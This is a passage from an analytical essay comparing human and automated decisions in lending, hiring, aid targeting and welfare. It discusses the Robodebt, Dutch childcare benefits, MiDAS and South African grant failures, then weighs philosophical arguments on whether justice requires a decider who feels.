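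That figure is startling in a sample where only 2.7 per cent of borrowers defaulted in that time. It applies only to the borrowers, about 8 in 100, for whom crossing a cutoff changed whether a person or a model decided, and I trust its direction more than its size. But Khoei's explanation is plausible. Human underwriters made smaller loans over shorter terms. They could give less weight to credit scores that pandemic relief had inflated, or see that layoffs were coming in a borrower's industry, while the models relied on data from before the pandemic.

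### Job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested automating one stage of a hiring decision, the interview. They worked with a recruitment firm hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines and randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice of the two. The agent followed the same guide as the recruiters. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview and decided whether to make an offer.

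The firm's recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse than human interviewers, but 9.73 per cent of the applicants it interviewed got an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by a person. Applicants interviewed by the agent were also 17 per cent more likely to work in the job for at least a month. The higher offer rate does not seem to reflect laxer hiring, because among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the agent were still 6 per cent more likely to last the month. The share of applicants reporting gender discrimination was 3.30 per cent after AI interviews and 5.98 per cent after human ones.

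In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They attribute the gain to consistency. Recruiters conduct the same interview in different ways, and some of that variation is noise. The AI agent's interviews were more uniform but still responded to what each applicant said. The study therefore supports a modest form of delegation, in which software gathers the evidence consistently and people judge it.

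The experiment gives less support to the claim that automation is cheap. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Technical problems affected 7 per cent of the AI interviews, and 5 per cent of applicants ended theirs because they would not talk to an AI. The experiment also covered only one provider, labour market and type of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out.

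### Cash transfers in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to the rural poor, but it had no register of household incomes. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped it use phone records instead, since poorer people use their phones differently from richer ones, and reported the work in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They surveyed a sample of subscribers about their living standards, trained a model to predict poverty from calling patterns, and used it to rank subscribers in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative districts. The programme could afford to pay 29 per cent of people there.

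The model missed 53 per cent of the poorest 29 per cent, the people the government most wanted to reach. It was still the best choice available, because the government's other options, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas or in certain occupations, would have missed between 59 and 78 per cent, and a lottery about 70.

Its advantage depended on which alternatives were available. In a simulated nationwide programme, simply paying farm workers did slightly better. A proxy means test, which estimates a household's living standard from things an interviewer can check, such as its possessions, did much better, missing 37 per cent when perfectly calibrated. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), but Togo had neither the data nor the time to build one.

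A later study in Bangladesh, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), compared the methods again, this time counting their cost. The researchers gathered phone records, surveyed 5,000 households and asked communities to rank their members by wealth. The task was to choose the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 households for payments of $300. Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but they require interviews, which use up money that could have gone to the poor. If a programme with $1 million had to screen 100,000 households, interviews at $4 each would take 40 per cent of its budget. The study concludes that phone-based selection is better value when the budget is small relative to the number of households, and that it would do the most for welfare in up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes.

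### Predicting the wrong thing

A system can predict accurately and still allocate badly if its designers chose the wrong thing to predict. A well-known example is the software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

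Better prediction would not have helped. In a hypothetical hospital, patients get extra care if their expected costs are at least 7,000 a year. The hospital spends 1,000 per chronic illness on patients in one group and 700 on patients in another, so patients in the first group qualify with seven illnesses while those in the second need ten. A model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would reproduce this gap, and checking its predictions against the billing records would reveal no errors.

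Phone records pose the same difficulty. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, trained models in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo to predict several measures of well-being. The correlation between predicted and actual household assets ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. For food security it ranged from 0.04 to 0.17, and for income it was about zero. Phone data can roughly identify people who have owned little for a long time, but they poorly predict who is hungry this month. A relief agency that used a wealth score to find hungry families would miss many of them.

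The evaluations also rely on indirect measures. The researchers in rural Togo had no data on household consumption there, so they judged the model against a proxy means test that captured about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. Staying in a job for a month is weak evidence of doing it well, so the later finding about productivity is important.

### Fewer errors, but more among the poorest

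Togo's programme paid people through their phones, so nobody without access to one could get the money, however good the model was. In a 2018–19 survey, 71 per cent of rural men and 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But they could check only households with phone records, so they could not detect the exclusion of women without phones.

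Averages can also hide gaps among people who are in the data. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs. The results showed parity overall but disparities by salary and age.

An automated system can make fewer errors than caseworkers overall but more errors among the poorest. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit, and 100 of them are much poorer than the rest. Caseworkers get 20 per cent of cases wrong in both groups. A system gets 10 per cent wrong among the better-off 900, but 40 per cent wrong among the poorest, who leave fewer records.

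| Who decides | Errors among the poorest 100 | Errors among the other 900 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| System | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Caseworkers for the poorest, system for the rest | 20 | 90 | 110 |

The system cuts mistakes by 35 per cent overall but doubles them among the poorest, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much worse a mistake is for someone very poor. If it does *w* times as much harm, the caseworkers cause 180 + 20*w* units of harm and the system causes 90 + 40*w*, so the system does less harm only while *w* is below 4.5. It could easily be higher than that if the same mistake means that one family misses a holiday and another goes without food.

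Splitting the work does better than either method alone, whatever the value of *w*. But an office can't sort applicants by poverty before assessing them, though it can usually see whose records are thin and send those files to a person.

### One mistake, thousands of times

A caseworker with a mistaken idea about irregular earnings harms only the applicants they handle, while a program built on the same idea harms everyone with irregular earnings. Suppose that either way 1,000 of 10,000 applicants get a wrong decision. If caseworkers each err independently in 10 per cent of cases, a second caseworker would correct about 900 of those mistakes on appeal. Running the same program again on the same data would correct none. Real caseworkers share training and prejudices, so an appeal would correct fewer than 900 mistakes, but it would still correct some.

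At the fully automated lenders Khoei studied, the rise in defaults was concentrated among borrowers with below-average incomes and credit scores, whose interest rates also rose. Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting moved only a modest number of applications to human underwriters, because they had too few and could not quickly hire more. Governments that automated welfare have repeated single errors on a much larger scale.

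Software owners can correct a repeated error everywhere at once, whereas the Dallas judges would have needed persuading one at a time. Coglianese similarly argues that designers can sometimes reduce bias by adjusting a model mathematically, with little loss of accuracy. But someone has to keep checking the model and its data. In Togo, when either was about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people dropped by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the model had gained over choosing by area.

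### Right answers and disputed criteria

The studies of loans, interviews and cash transfers could all check decisions against an independent measure, such as whether a borrower repaid or what a household owned. For tasks like these, Coglianese suggests a sensible trial before an agency automates its decisions. The agency would run the system on randomly selected cases that officials also decide as usual, and panels of experts would study any disagreements.

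Disability claims are harder to check. To qualify, a person must have a condition that prevents them from doing any substantial paid work. In the last two steps of the assessment, the decider judges whether the claimant could return to an old job or do another one. The share of decisions made at those steps rose from 29 per cent in 2000 to 49 per cent in 2014, according to GAO. Later events can't settle whether a decision was right, since a claimant who takes a job after a refusal may be ruining their health to pay the rent. A model trained on past decisions would learn a blend of the judges' standards, including those of the judge who granted 7 per cent of claims and the judge who granted 90 per cent. It would treat similar claimants alike, which is fairer, but nobody could show that the blended standard was correct.

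Designers also have to state a system's objective in mathematical terms. Coglianese hopes this will push legislators to write clearer laws. Until they do, designers will settle questions that the law left open.

Sometimes the people affected have their own view of the criteria. In community-based targeting, neighbours decide together which households need help most. *AllotNet* (2026) summarises the research by saying that this "trades accuracy for legitimacy", but some of the apparent errors may not be errors. Neighbours might rank a widow with a sick child as poorer than her spending suggests, and an evaluator who measures need by spending would count that as a mistake. Whether the evaluator is right depends on whether the programme should measure need by spending, which more data on household spending cannot settle.

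## What happened when welfare decisions were automated?

Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and South Africa each automated part of their welfare systems. Courts, auditors or inquiries later found that each had wrongly refused people money or demanded it back. Critics often cite these cases to show the danger of deciding without empathy. The cases became famous because they went wrong, so they are good evidence of why automation fails but not of how often. The software caused some of the harm, but the rest came from harsh laws, pressure to save money and officials who saw what was happening and carried on, so an empathic official could have prevented only part of it.

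### Robodebt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who earns nothing one fortnight gets help then. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services estimated many people's fortnightly earnings instead of checking them, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, explains how it worked in her final report. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the opening.

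The department compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office, sometimes only as an annual figure, with what the person had declared. If the two differed, it told the person to explain online. If the person did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the income evenly across the fortnights. Where that average exceeded what the person was allowed to earn, the department inferred an overpayment and demanded the money back, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

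Suppose a woman is out of work and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, then stops claiming when she finds a job that pays 2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing. But the software averages her annual earnings of 26,000 to 1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 100 a fortnight, her apparent overpayment is 450 a fortnight, or 5,850 in all, and the penalty adds 585.

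The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but only to find files worth checking. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies and left it to recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect to raise most debts by averaging.

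The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that Holmes identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices and was confident there had been others. The government abandoned the method after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. It then cancelled the debts and promised refunds.

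In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The robodebt scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, AAP reports. In 2015 ministers expected the package that included it to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The faulty method was in use before the software. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme that raised debts from the same tax data when people did not respond, and those debts were just as unsound. The software allowed the method to be used on many more cases. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed 43 years to process the discrepancies Robodebt was meant to handle. The pressure came from the budget rather than the law, which required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income. The savings depended on keeping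 staff out of the process.

An empathic official would have asked the woman when she started her job, but so would a thorough official with no feelings about her. Before Robodebt, officers routinely contacted people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays working parents part of the cost of childcare in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Parents must pay the rest themselves. For years, officials and judges read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing, so the authority would reclaim the entire year's allowance.

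Suppose childcare costs 10,000 a year, the state pays 90 per cent, and a mother can prove she paid only 800 of her 1,000 share. If the authority counted the costs she could document, it would pay 90 per cent of 9,800, or 8,820, and ask for 180 back. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have to repay the full 9,000, fifty times as much.

Officials also refused the usual affordable repayment plan to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs. The authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though this does not prove that the debts were the reason.

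Part of the damage came from a model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to score applications for risk. The highest-scoring applications went to staff for checking. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Staff were not told why the model had picked a file, so they could not tell parents what the suspicion was or notice when there was no good reason for it.

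Officials also caused harm without using a model. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined one such operation and found that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families.

Most of the financial ruin in the scandal came from the repayment rule and the people who applied it. If the authority had replaced its selection model with a lottery, foreign parents would no longer have faced extra checks, but the mother who was missing 200 would still have owed 9,000 once she was selected. If it had kept the model and changed the rule, it would still have discriminated in whom it checked, which is a serious wrong, but it would have billed her 180. Parents were also suffering under the rule well before 2013. Ranchordás presents the scandal as an example of how automating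 administrative law makes it inaccurate and unfair to vulnerable people, which describes the model well but not the rule.

Those people included judges. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the rule until October 2019. It then decided that the law allowed the authority to reduce what a parent had to repay. The law itself had not changed, so officials and judges had had more room for mercy than they used.

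Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were victims, and the government has since accepted that there were more than 40,000. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents. The cabinet resigned the following month, and the government offered each victim at least 30,000 euros.

An empathic official could have phoned about the missing receipt, allowed more time to find it, or refused to stop 232 families' payments because one agency was under suspicion. But as the courts then interpreted the rule, the official could not have cut the debt from 9,000 to 180. Helping this mother required changing the rule, and that required someone with influence to take up the cause of thousands of parents, most of whom they would never meet.

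In 2013 Dutch journalists revealed that gangs had brought Bulgarians into the country to claim allowances fraudulently, and members of parliament demanded tougher checks. The public's anger on behalf of taxpayers was understandable, but a few vivid cases of fraud made politicians forget the much larger number of parents who had only lost a receipt, much as Bloom would predict.

### MiDAS

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to detect unemployment insurance fraud. It compared claimants' records with employers' reports and, when the two did not match, sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant failed to answer in time, or gave an answer that the program treated as incriminating, the software could make a finding of fraud by itself. Many people had stopped claiming benefits long before and never saw the questionnaire.

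In two years the system accused more than 60,000 people, over five times as many as earlier staff investigations had, according to The Nation's *We All Hate AI*. The state commonly demanded between $10,000 and $50,000, and sometimes more than $187,000. The sums were large because Michigan law allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so someone wrongly accused of taking $3,000 would owe $15,000 before interest. The Nation reports that thousands of people were arrested, went bankrupt or were evicted, and that at least one died by suicide.

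The commonly cited 93 per cent error rate for the system comes from a review of about 22,000 cases that the software decided alone. A fuller state review covered almost 63,000 cases.

| Who made the finding of fraud | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some involvement of staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when staff took part, so their involvement probably spared thousands of people a false accusation. But the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff involvement was also a poor safeguard, because more than two in five of the findings staff helped to make were still wrong, nearly 10,000 in all.

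Michigan's penalty was for fraud, which requires intent, whereas the Dutch authority could demand full repayment over a missing payment without proving bad faith. A mismatch in the records shows that somebody's figure is wrong, but not whether the claimant lied, misread the form or relied on an employer who made the mistake. Ranchordás cites researchers who found that MiDAS was more likely than a human to treat small mistakes as signs of fraud. Judging what another person meant takes cognitive empathy, and this is the clearest of the four cases in which an empathic official would have changed the result by talking to the claimant.

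The state had less reason to want such conversations, because it was short of money when it introduced the system and penalties brought money in. Michigan stopped letting the software decide alone in 2015 and later refunded some of what it had taken. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, which would be about $320 for each person the system accused.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

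South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults left without an income by the pandemic. It pays R370 a month, about 23 US dollars. People apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency then checks their names against government databases, including those for tax and unemployment insurance. It also asks the banks each month how much money has come into each applicant's account. If more than R624 came in, the agency refuses the grant for that month, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative who has no account.

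New regulations in April 2022 required everyone to apply online and gave the bank check priority over the databases when they conflicted. Applications fell from more than 15.8 million in March to 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, so the software was not the only reason for the drop. Later that year, after a legal challenge, the government raised the limit to R624.

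Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the system in court. They cited a 2021 research report suggesting that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people (35 per cent) were wrongly refused, mainly because the unemployment data were one to two years old. People who appealed could not submit new evidence, so an applicant whom the database wrongly listed as employed could not prove otherwise. A human tribunal reviewing the appeal would see the same mistaken record.

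In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ruled against the government on nearly every point. He held that the agency could not restrict applications to the internet when many of the poorest applicants have no smartphone. He ruled that "income" means money someone receives regularly, so a gift or one-off payment does not count. He found the bank check unfair and unreasonable, and noted that the agency itself had called it a blunt instrument in its reports. He also found that the government was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. GroundUp reports that he ordered the government to accept applications in person, and to raise the grant and the income limit progressively (GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*).

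The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. By late November the court had not ruled, and the social development department was delaying its plan for a permanent income grant until it did, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About 8 million people receive the current grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

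Herman van Eeden, who represented the department and the agency, told the appeal judges that replacing the automated process with a human one would cause "administrative paralysis". He had a point, since the system holds about 15 million people, and spending ten minutes a month on each would take officials 2.5 million hours a month, the full time of nearly 17,000 staff. Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, answered that they wanted an office where the minority who cannot apply online could apply in person, not a replacement for the automated process.

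An official with time to review each refusal would ask where the money in the account had come from, and would find many people eligible. But the budget was too small to pay everyone below the income limit. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below it and budgeted for about 10.5 million at most. Paying all 18.3 million R370 a month would cost roughly R81 billion a year, while the Treasury allocated R33.6 billion for 2024/25. With that budget, a more accurate system would have approved more people and run out of money sooner.

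The Treasury denies that it designed the checks to exclude eligible people. It told the appeal court that any sensible system needs safeguards against fraud, and that the campaigners' demands would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. Brickhill replied that a government that cannot afford to pay everyone should change the criteria openly. His argument holds even if the Treasury's figures are right. If the government had set a lower income limit instead of rationing the grant through faulty databases, it would have refused many of the same people, but they would have known why, and voters could have judged the choice.

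In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful. He thinks governments should monitor them closely to make sure they meet constitutional requirements.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

The American WISeR pilot, which began on 1 January 2026, built a financial incentive into an automated system from the start. It covers Medicare patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to a short list of treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implants that stimulate nerves, and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors either ask for approval beforehand or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private contractors screen the requests and claims with the help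 of AI, and Medicare pays them out of the savings their refusals produce, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*.

Under that arrangement a contractor can profit from a wrong refusal. Let *V* be the price of a treatment, *s* the contractor's share of the savings, *q* the chance that the refusal is overturned, and *F* the contractor's loss if it is. A wrong refusal then earns the contractor *sV*(1 − *q*) − *qF* on average. In an invented example where the treatment costs 10,000 and both *s* and *q* are 10 per cent, the contractor gains an average of 900 before penalties, so *F* would have to be 9,000 to cancel the gain. Few people appeal, so *q* is usually small. Medicare could correct this by auditing a random sample of refusals and fining the contractor for the wrong ones, which would raise *q* without relying on patients to complain.

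There is still little evidence on results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation alleges a high rate of refusal, which could mean that contractors are removing waste or that they are denying necessary care. The share of refusals that doctors overturn on appeal and the health of patients whom the contractors turned down would be more informative.

A compassionate clinician at one of these contractors might call the patient's doctor before recommending a refusal, but the clinician's employer earns more from refusals. None of the compliance officers in the other cases had an employer whose fee depended so directly on refusing.

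### Did caseworkers' empathy act as a brake?

Some Australian officials raised concerns about the scheme. In late 2014, before it began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Early the next year, an official named Kimber drafted an email saying that existing law did not support the proposal, but someone later toned down the wording, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and the help desk about her concerns with debts raised from averaged income. She told the Royal Commission she had warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. Nobody acted on her warnings, and she retired in mid-2017, The Canberra Times reports.

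In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had wronged the parents in one of its anti-fraud operations and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

But the Australian Public Service Commission, which examined the conduct of officials involved in Robodebt, found that almost all of them failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged. The proposal that went to Australia's Cabinet in 2015 left out averaging and falsely stated that the scheme would not change how the department assessed income. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Mark Withnell, a senior manager, intentionally misled officials of the other department while they were preparing that proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, intentionally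 misled the Ombudsman when he examined the scheme in 2017. The investigation cleared four other people. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to the investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

Wilson's case is a particular problem for the view that understanding leads to restraint. The Mandarin reports that she had emailed her own concerns about the averaging when officials were developing the proposal, but two years later she helped to hide the fault.

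The people who reviewed individual cases could not stop the scheme either. Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no court had to decide the question for everyone, and the department kept sending notices to other people. The ruling cleared the debt of the person who had appealed, but it did not help the hundreds of thousands who had not.

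The cases give only weak support to the idea that caseworkers' empathy limits harm. Before Robodebt, the main protection was a procedure that required an officer to look at the file and contact the person before raising a debt, whether or not the officer cared. Slow work also protected people, since an office that can review 20,000 files a year can harm at most 20,000 people a year with a bad method. In the Netherlands, officials dealt with parents for more than a decade without either protection, because the rule required them to demand full repayment and every case they handled was correct under that rule.

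Empathy may still explain why Taylor noticed a problem that others overlooked. She saw the files and could imagine what a false debt would do to the person receiving it. But she had no authority to halt a debt, and nobody above her had to answer what she wrote. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, and that managers have a process for reviewing and responding to staff feedback. It also recommended that senior executives spend some time in frontline roles. Meeting claimants might make an executive more reluctant to approve a scheme like Robodebt, though it would not have told Wilson anything new. Requiring managers to respond to staff is the more promising change, because it does not depend on the managers' sympathy.

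## Does a just decision need a decider who can feel?

Making managers answer their staff might have stopped Robodebt even if nobody in the department had felt anything for the people it billed. Some philosophers hold that a decision made without feeling is defective even when the procedure is good and the result is correct. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that people need for moral decisions, which include decisions about who gets benefits and who bears burdens. Three arguments that this lack would make a decision unjust concern the reasons a decider acts for, the circumstances that rules leave out, and respect for the person affected.

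### Acting for moral reasons

The argument from moral agency runs as follows:

1. To decide justly how to treat someone, a decider must act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can act for moral reasons.
3. Automated decision systems feel nothing.
4. So automated decision systems cannot decide justly.

*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) defends premise 2. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, without joy or remorse. Véliz thinks algorithms are zombies of a limited kind, because they can replace people in tasks such as choosing job candidates but feel nothing.

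Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping. A person who did that would be responding to a reason, because people know what aching arms feel like and can want the ache to stop, whereas the robot would only be following an instruction. Its designers could give it a list of weighted "values", but Véliz argues that something that feels nothing does not value anything, so the list would not supply moral reasons. She thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is enough, even if a decider has not had the particular experience in question. People who have never given birth, for example, can want to ease the pain of labour.

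On this view, greater intelligence would not make an automated system a moral agent. Psychopaths can be clever and can discuss moral arguments, but they feel no guilt, and Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Even Prinz, who denies that moral judgement requires empathy, thinks it requires emotions of some kind.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that machines cannot make moral decisions, because it makes no sense to imagine guilt blighting a machine's life. He gives the example of Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals, follows its recommendation and sleeps well that night. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage. Nobody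 would criticize Brian, because it makes no difference who does the sum. Adam's choice is different, because if it turns out badly he will feel remorse, and the app cannot feel it for him.

Premise 3 is reasonable for present systems. Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who says algorithms do feel.

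Premise 2 is harder to defend. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. None of these capacities requires feeling. A machine that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want relief, that causing pain is wrong and that pain changes how people behave. It could treat a bystander's likely injury as a reason to avoid a shortcut and take the longer route. People sometimes decide this way too, following their reasoning when their feelings favor another choice or when they feel nothing either way.

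Véliz would answer that such a machine believes pain matters but doesn't care about it. Semler points to a popular theory that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not any feeling comes with it. If that theory is right, a machine could care in the relevant sense. The machine's behavior cannot settle the dispute, because a zombie, which feels nothing, would behave exactly as a person does.

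In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing systems are not moral agents because they have no beliefs or desires and because language models reason too poorly to understand morality. The evidence about reasoning comes from models of 2024 and earlier, which failed at long multiplication and abandoned correct answers when a user raised invalid objections. Language models now reason far better, so that part of the argument is out of date. The claim about beliefs and desires depends less on test results.

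Premise 1 is the weakest because it rests on a confusion between what makes a decider praiseworthy and what an applicant is due. Véliz relies on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that people deserve moral praise for a right action only if they did it for the reasons that make it right. But if a benefits officer approves an eligible claim only because she wants to finish before lunch, the claimant still gets the money he is entitled to, even though she deserves no praise.

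The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that acting rightly sometimes requires the right intentions. They give the example of a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does it out of racial hatred, which shows that a bad reason can spoil an otherwise permissible act. A foreign parent in the Netherlands could likewise object to a check that officials made because of her nationality, even if it found a real mistake. But software that counts income has no hatred to act on, and the example does not show that having no reasons is as bad as having vicious ones. A hospital that draws lots between two equally sick patients treats them fairly, although a lottery has no intentions.

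Human officials also often decide without feeling. Danielsen (2023), in *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the Workplace*, draws on the sociologist Max Weber's account of reasoning that applies general rules "without regard to persons". A clerk who looks up a child's allowance in a table reasons this way. If every just decision required feeling, the clerk would be acting unjustly. More plausibly, the allowance is just because the people who drew up the table had good reasons for it and will answer for the results.

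That suggests a weaker premise, that somebody must act for moral reasons when an institution chooses its criteria and somebody must take responsibility for what follows. Automation is compatible with this premise, but Véliz and Sparrow both insist on the responsibility. Véliz worries that people who call an algorithm a moral agent will excuse its makers and owners, and she says that punishing a robot would only be a show. Sparrow holds that designers or users are responsible even for situations they could not foresee, and that when the stakes are high enough this may be a strong reason not to use the system. One of his examples is software that decides whether to foreclose on a mortgage. He thinks such software should take account of what happens to the owners.

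It can still be unclear who is responsible for an automated decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), philosophers have usually pictured a person whose action has direct and well-defined consequences, and computers complicate that picture. Semler discusses "agency laundering", in which people use a complicated system to distance themselves from a decision. Institutions also do the opposite, blaming someone who worked with the system but could not control it. An agency can prevent both by naming, before the system runs, the people who will answer for its criteria and mistakes, and by giving them the power to change it.

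### Noticing the exception

The argument from the particular case says nothing about feeling in its premises:

1. A just decision takes account of every circumstance that matters.
2. No finite set of rules or variables, written in advance, covers every circumstance that could matter.
3. Automated decision systems take account only of what their rules or variables cover.
4. So a just decision needs a decider who can notice what the rules left out.

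Reuben Binns, who studies computing and law, describes the legal ideal of individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits instead of generalizing from other cases, and treats it as a reason to keep human judgement in the process. Household A's debt deduction, in the hardship fund, is the sort of circumstance a form leaves out.

Véliz illustrates premise 2 with a programmer who wants software not to make people suffer and might tell it not to make them cry. That rule would wrongly forbid vaccinating a child. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but other cases will turn up, and the software will always be following a proxy for morality. Statistical scores have a similar weakness. A lender's model may have learned that missed payments predict default, but too few borrowers have missed payments because they were in a coma for the model to learn what missed payments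 indicate in that case.

Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum argue in MIT Sloan Management Review that judgement relies on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning, and that people lose its moral dimension when they replace it with calculation. Imagining another person's day helps an official see what a form leaves out, but this takes only cognitive empathy, which means understanding the person's situation without needing to share their feelings.

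Premise 3 is true of a fixed formula like Nebraska's but less true of language models, because a model that reads household A's letter can pick up the debt deduction even if no form mentions it. Semler argues more generally that if the problem is that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, it lies in how people program machines. A machine that learned to weigh considerations without a rulebook might avoid it without feeling anything.

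Household A may not know that the deduction matters, though, and may leave it out of the letter. A good caseworker would ask about it, and so might software that conducts interviews, like the recruiting agent in the Philippines. The system also needs permission to act on what it finds. If a language model summarizes a letter perfectly but then passes an income figure to a fixed formula, the exception has no effect on the decision.

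Officials miss exceptions too, as Doug Straub's assessor did. As Bloom would expect, they also make exceptions they shouldn't, because a moving letter can attract attention that a dull one deserves more. The number of exceptions noticed is therefore a poor measure of individual justice.

In an invented example, 10,000 people apply to a fund, and 300 of them have a relevant circumstance that the form has no box for. Software that uses only the form gets those 300 cases wrong and the rest right. Officials who review every case with full discretion spot half of the 300, but they also make unjustified exceptions in 5 per cent of the 9,700 ordinary cases. They miss 150 people and make 485 unjustified exceptions, for a total of 635 mistakes, more than twice as many as the software. The officials would make fewer mistakes than the software only if they made unjustified exceptions in fewer than about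 1.5 per cent of ordinary cases.

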